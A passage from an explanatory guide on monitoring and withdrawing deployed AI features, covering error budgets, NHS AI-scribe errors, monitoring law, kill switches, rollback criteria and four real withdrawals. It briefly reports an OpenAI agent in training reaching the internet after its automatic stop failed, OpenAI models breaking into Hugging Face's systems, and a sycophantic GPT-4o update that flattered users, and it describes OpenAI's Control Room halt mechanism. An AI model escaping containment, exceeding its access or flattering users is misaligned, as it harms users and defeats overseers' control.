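An *error budget* applies a similar rule to live services. It comes from site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running large online services. The team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treats the other 0.1% as a budget, which allows 100 failures in 100,000 requests. While failures stay within the budget, engineers can release new versions freely. Once the budget runs out, they stop adding features and work on reliability.

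The rule saves engineers and product managers from arguing about every release, and it allows some failures because a perfect service would cost too much. It works for the travel assistant's outages because software can count them and most delay customers by a similar amount of time. Wrong answers are harder to count. If the grader finds five serious errors in 500 answers, the week's total could plausibly be from 75 to 540, so the agency may not know whether it is within its budget.

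Wrong answers also differ greatly in severity. With a single budget, an assistant that gave fewer wrong luggage allowances could wrongly tell more travellers that they don't need a visa without exceeding it. Weighting the errors, as Bajaj does, helps only if the weights reflect the differences in harm. The agency could instead set a separate budget for each level of severity, with no transfers between them.

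An unspent budget also encourages engineers to take more risks. That is reasonable when the risk is a page that fails to load, but a hospital shouldn't try a riskier dose assistant because it has injured fewer patients than its limit allows. Pausing new releases prevents the many outages that result from recent changes, but it may not help much with a language model, which keeps making errors even when nobody changes anything. If serious errors exceed their budget, the agency has to reduce the assistant's use or improve its protections.

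### AI scribes in the NHS

In England's National Health Service, AI scribes have spread faster than the means of monitoring them. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* notes that health services have been told to deploy scribes "at pace", while guidance on evaluation and monitoring is due during 2026 and 2027. It cites a study in which scribes shortened appointments by 8.2% and increased direct interaction with patients by 23.5%, but there are no comparable national figures for errors.

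Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, looked into AI scribes after patients reported errors in their records. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and stories from 44 members of the public. Several patients had found errors that staff had missed. One of them, a healthcare professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis. These cases don't give an error rate because people chose whether to send in their stories. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

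The Guardian reported on the watchdog's warning on 31 August. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the cases. One scribe left out "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant that the test showed no damage of a kind found in multiple sclerosis. Another recorded an instruction to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

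The NHS can't rely on patients to report such errors. In the poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of them probably had appointments without one, but patients who don't know about a scribe can't report a mistake as the scribe's. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British general practitioners in August 2025, 45 of the 141 who used a scribe said that errors happened often or always. For 20 of them, the errors had significant or critical implications. But 78 of the 141 rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones.

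NHS England tells health services to audit notes continually and to collect their monitoring data independently of the supplier. But Fairweather (2026), in *Who audits the AI scribe?*, points out that nobody specifies how many notes to check, how often, what to compare them against, or what error rate is acceptable. Many services customarily audit five to ten records per clinician a year, mostly to see whether entries have a date, a signature and a plan. If 5% of notes contained a serious error, an audit of ten would find none about 60% of the time, even if the auditor recognised every error.

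To recognise errors, the auditor needs to know what the doctor and patient said. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that services should normally delete recordings and transcripts once they have a verified summary, unless there is a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring performance. A clinic therefore has to decide in advance to keep a random sample of them, and should tell patients that it does. To grade 1,600 notes, a hundred clinics using the same scribe could each grade 16 and combine the results, provided they used the same definitions of an error.

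### Legal duties to monitor

In Britain, the duty to monitor an AI scribe depends partly on whether it counts as a medical device. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), classes a scribe as a device if it orders tests without a clinician's approval or suggests diagnoses, but not if it only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters for a clinician to review.

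NHS England says that after launch, device makers must run a surveillance system, investigate and correct problems, and send the MHRA trend reports and periodic summaries. They must also report serious incidents, including ones that might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health. Fairweather notes that most scribe makers have no such duty, because their products aren't devices.

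In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes do more than record, because they select what is important enough to include in a summary. The college notes that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as devices to appear on the NHS list, and it wants systems that detect harm. The MHRA's position relies on clinicians reviewing each note, but reviewers often miss omissions, so the college is right to want monitoring whether or not scribes count as devices.

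The EU's AI Act sets monitoring duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after launch. Under the original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, this duty lasts for the system's whole lifetime, and the provider may use data from the organisations that deploy it. Article 73 also requires reports of serious incidents, partly so that authorities can act in time, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025).

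Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A hospital using the dose assistant would therefore need a way to stop it that still lets nurses look up doses. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

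## Kill switches and the conditions for rolling back

When monitoring reveals a serious fault, the team often has to act before anyone knows the cause. A kill switch turns off the whole feature, but sometimes a smaller change is enough and leaves more people with something that works.

### Ways to pull back

Suppose the bank's assistant starts quoting wrong overdraft fees on the day its supplier changes the model. The bank could limit the damage in several ways:

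| Control | Effect on customers | When it makes sense | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the assistant off | Staff get every question | The harm is severe or the cause unknown | Enough staff |
| Return to an earlier model or prompt | The assistant works as it did before | The trouble began with a change | An earlier version that still runs |
| Remove one topic or tool | Staff get only the overdraft questions | The errors are all in one area | A setting for each topic and tool |
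| Cut the share of customers | Most customers go back to staff | The evidence is still weak | A way to divide customers |

The earlier version may no longer exist, because suppliers typically retire a model after 12 to 18 months, according to *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co. *The Cost of Reversal*, on the same blog, recommends specifying an exact model version instead of accepting the supplier's default, so that the team decides when to change. The bank should restore the old prompt and model together, unless it has tested one without the other.

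If a shop's AI assistant issues wrong refunds, disconnecting it from the payment system stops them at once. Blocking a topic is less reliable, because the router that detects questions on that topic will miss some of them.

Reducing the share of customers who have the feature from 100% to 10% lowers the harm per hour by 90%, but the remaining customers face the same risk as before. The bank can justify exposing them while it investigates a doubtful signal, but this is hard to justify once it has confirmed a severe fault.

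### What a kill switch needs in order to work

Engineers usually widen a release with a *launch flag*, a setting that controls what share of users have the feature. The kill-switch post describes a hypothetical team that deletes this flag in a routine clean-up once all users have its document summariser. Six weeks later the supplier updates the model, the summariser starts inventing clauses in legal documents, and the engineer on call can stop it only by releasing new software. The story is plausible because the flag looks redundant after a successful launch. The post recommends a permanent switch, separate from the launch flag, with its own owner.

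The switch also needs a fallback that can handle every question. With both protections in place, the bank's staff answer about 15,000 questions a month. If the bank turned the assistant off, they would get all 100,000, more than six times as many. The bank could plan to put fraud and debt questions first and show everyone else a page of fees and opening hours. The post suggests giving the switch several settings, including using a more cautious model, abstaining more often and showing a fixed text, so that nobody has to invent a fallback during an emergency.

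Someone on duty must be authorized to use the switch without a manager's approval. The instructions should name the switch's exact setting, describe what customers see in each position, and list who may change it.

Teams also need to test the switch, because a later software change can disable it without anyone noticing. tianpan.co suggests testing it every quarter in a copy of the live system. The test should check whether the switch also stops work already under way, such as queued emails or scheduled payments. Timing the test shows how long a real shutdown would take.

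### How much harm builds up during an incident

The number of bad outputs in an incident depends on how long the fault lasts:

**harm in an incident = requests per hour × bad-output rate × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)**

The bank's assistant receives 91,000 questions a month, or about 125 an hour. Suppose a model update raises the rate of severe errors that reach customers to 1%. The bank takes 24 hours to notice, three to decide what to do and one to turn the assistant off. In those 28 hours, 125 × 0.01 × 28 = 35 severe errors reach customers, about ten times as many as in a normal month.

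| Change to the bank's response | Detect | Decide | Stop | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | 35 |
| Instant switch | 24 hours | 3 hours | 0 | 34 |
| Engineer on duty may act alone | 24 hours | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 32 |
| Faster detection | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | 10 |
| All of these | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 0 | 5 |

An instant kill switch prevents only about one of the 35 errors, while faster detection prevents 25, because most of the harm happens before anyone knows about the fault.

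Detecting the fault in four hours is realistic if someone is always grading. If 1% of answers contain a severe error, a person who checks 25 random answers an hour will find the first one after four hours on average, but there is still a 13% chance that a full day's 200 answers contain none. If the grader works only on weekdays, a fault that starts on Friday evening can go undetected all weekend.

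Engineers find a fault much faster when it makes software fail visibly. In July 2025, a faulty code change caused many requests to one of OpenAI's models and some ChatGPT searches to fail. Engineers rolled it back after 55 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). A wrong overdraft fee produces no error message, so the bank's technical dashboards would look normal.

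Stopping a system can take longer than detecting the fault. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet in September 2026. An alert followed within about 12 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. Once a team detects faults within minutes, an untested kill switch can account for most of the harm.

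### What OpenAI's 35-second halt covers

In November 2026 OpenAI described a much faster way to stop its models, within 35 seconds. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out OpenAI's safeguards for research, use by its own staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the 35-second halt applies to the research stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind it, which tracks research jobs that run a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

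凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. When monitoring software flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

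The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, so they don't include the time to detect a problem or make that decision. At the bank's volume, about one answer goes out in 35 seconds. The figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own way of taking a model down.

Product teams could design their features to *fail closed*, as Control Room does. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it controls. This suits the dose assistant better than the note rewriter, whose errors do little harm.

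### Writing rollback criteria before launch

"Roll back if quality drops significantly" is a poor criterion because people can argue about what counts as significant while the errors continue. A usable one specifies what to count, over what period, how many cases are too many and what happens then. The bank might adopt these:

| What the bank finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| One confirmed answer containing another customer's data | Turn the assistant off |
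| Four confirmed severe errors of other kinds in a week | Turn the assistant off |
| Eight costly errors in a weekly sample of 1,000 answers | Return to the previous version |
| No graded answers for 24 hours | Cut the share to 10% of customers, and turn the assistant off after another 24 hours |

One leak of another customer's data is enough to justify rolling back the feature if engineers have blocked the assistant from accessing other customers' records. The leak proves that the block has failed, and other customers may already be affected.

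The same rule wouldn't work for bad advice about fraud. The bank expects the assistant to make 3.4 severe errors a month even when nothing has gone wrong, nearly all of them bad advice. If the bank turned the assistant off after a single severe error, it would do so in more than half of all weeks. With a threshold of four a week, chance alone would trigger a shutdown in fewer than 1% of weeks. These figures assume the bank finds every severe error. If it finds only half, a threshold of three gives about the same rate of false alarms.

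Waiting for four victims before withdrawing the assistant is justified, though it may seem callous, because the bank knew at launch that the assistant would make some severe errors, and the staff who would replace it make them too. If one such error were enough to withdraw the assistant, the bank shouldn't have launched it with an expected 3.4 a month. The bank should still investigate each case at once, and it can send similar questions to staff in the meantime.

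Less serious errors need a threshold based on their rate, because some are expected every week. With its filter in place, the assistant makes about three costly errors per 1,000 answers. If the bank checks a sample of 1,000 answers each week and sets the threshold at eight errors, the sample would reach it by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate tripled, the sample would have a 68% chance of reaching the threshold each week.

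Losing the ability to monitor should itself count as a trigger. A week with no reported errors may mean only that nobody was checking, and a 1% fault would produce 210 severe errors in that week. The bank shouldn't keep serving everyone just because it has no evidence of harm.

The criteria should also cover what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for this in the company's research. If staff can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The same rule would cut the bank's decision time from three hours to half an hour, but it would also cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

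### False alarms

The bank can work out how many unnecessary shutdowns are worth accepting. Turning the assistant off loses the bank the savings it provides, which are about $342,000 a month, or $470 an hour. A 1% fault causes 1.25 severe errors an hour, which is $6,250 of harm at the bank's minimum price of $5,000 each. A shutdown is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 470 ÷ 6,250, or about 7.5%, so the bank should act even if nine in ten such alarms are false.

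For a fault one tenth as bad, the chance would have to exceed 75%. In that case, the bank should start with a smaller step, such as removing one topic, while it checks.

This calculation assumes that staff can take over. If fraud victims would have to wait hours, turning the assistant off could itself cause severe harm, so the bank would need stronger evidence before doing it. The same is true of the dose assistant if nurses injure more patients without it.

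False alarms also make people slower to respond to the next one. After several unnecessary shutdowns, the engineer on duty may wait for more proof, especially if a manager complained about the last one. The bank should review each false alarm to improve the signal that caused it, and it shouldn't penalise the person who followed the rule.

### Switching back on

Before launch, the team should also write down the conditions for restarting the feature, because during a shutdown it will be under pressure to restore the service. After the fee errors, the bank could require that its engineers can reproduce and explain the fault, that the corrected version passes tests on new questions, and that monitoring would now catch a similar fault sooner. The bank should also contact the customers who received wrong answers, which it can do only if it kept records of who received them.

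The assistant received 3,500 questions during the 28-hour incident. Engineers can run all of them, along with the new questions, through the corrected version without putting any customer at risk.

The bank could then restart with 10% of customers, which gives about 300 answers a day. If 300 answers contain no severe errors, the bank can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the severe error rate is below 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate has returned to its usual level of about one in 27,000.

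Sometimes a fault disappears before anyone finds the cause, perhaps because the supplier changed the model again. Another change could bring the fault back, so the bank should treat the restart as a new release and expand access in stages.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research jobs in which a model could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided on each job separately. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes first.

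### Why withdrawal gets harder over time

A rollback restores the old software, but people may not be able to return to their old way of working. *The Cost of Reversal* gives the example of an assistant that drafts people's emails. After three months they are out of practice at writing the first sentence themselves, and they complain that they can't get started without the assistant. The post includes no measurements of this effect. An organisation can also lose its old way of working. If the bank dismisses most of its staff after the launch, it can still switch the feature off, but it will no longer have the staff to do the work without it.

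Losing those staff also changes what the assistant should be compared with. A year after launch, withdrawing it may leave customers in a long queue, so an assistant that the bank would have rejected at launch could be the less harmful option. The bank should therefore look for reasons to withdraw it in the first few months, and review the evidence again before dismissing anyone.

Users can grow attached to a particular model as well as to the feature. According to tianpan.co, petitions against OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026 gathered thousands of signatures. Some people had built their work around the model, and others felt an emotional bond with it. Such complaints show that people will miss a feature. That is some evidence that the feature helps them but weak evidence that it is safe, because people can also like a feature that harms them.

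*The Cost of Reversal* recommends planning a feature's retirement before launch, including what users will get instead and how much notice they will have. It also suggests briefly turning the feature off for a small group to see how many people depend on it. That test is reasonable for an email assistant, but if people rely on a tool in an emergency, it is safer to ask them how much they depend on it.

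### Four real withdrawals

Two of these features produced output the companies hadn't intended, and the other two let people do harm that the companies could have foreseen.

| Feature | Problem | Trigger | Time to act | What the company couldn't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth image generation, July 2026 | Foreseeable misuse | Shared screenshots and researchers' warnings | About a day after the announcement | Fake images already shared |
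| Meta's Instagram image tool, July 2026 | Foreseeable misuse | Privacy complaints | Three days after launch | Copies of images that users had saved |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Model error | User feedback and internal signals | Three days to a partial fix, about five to a full rollback | Advice people had already followed |
| Apple's AI news summaries, January 2025 | Model error | Complaints from news organisations | About five weeks after the BBC complained | False headlines people had already read |

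These cases all attracted public attention, so they don't show how quickly companies usually act. Companies probably pulled the two image tools faster because anyone could see what was wrong with the pictures and nobody had come to depend on tools that were only days old.

Google Earth's new tool let people add AI-generated scenes to satellite images. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, used it to insert a nuclear reactor that doesn't exist (Combs, 2026, *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*). Experts warned that convincing fakes could damage public trust and make fact-checking harder (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*). People had the tool for less than a day before Google rolled it back (Bonifacic, 2026, *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools*).

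In a statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), Google acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It said users had shared screenshots of generated images that appeared to break its rules, and that it would work on stronger guardrails. It also pointed out that the images carried watermarks and didn't appear in other people's view of Google Earth. Those protections do little against a screenshot on social media if viewers don't notice the watermark. The tool did what its users asked, so an ordinary error rate would not have revealed the problem, but a tester who tried to fake a military site could have found it before launch.

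Meta's tool let anyone generate an image of another person by typing that person's public Instagram username. Public accounts were included unless their owners opted out. After three days, Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026). Opting out didn't remove existing images, and Meta's policy was not to notify the people shown in them. A staged release would have given these people limited protection, because even 1% of users could have made images from any public account.

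OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the faulty update.

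Numerical criteria alone might not have caught this fault. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it early. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". Its launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. A team could add a similar rule to its rollback criteria by letting a named expert pause a feature over a concern that the metrics don't cover.

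Apple's feature condensed several phone notifications into one line. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts falsely said a man accused of murder had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, so the error also damaged a publisher that had no control over the feature. Apple first promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. On 16 January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, but only in a test version of its next iPhone software. Most users had to wait for the general release on 27 January, and anyone who didn't install it kept the summaries unless they turned them off.
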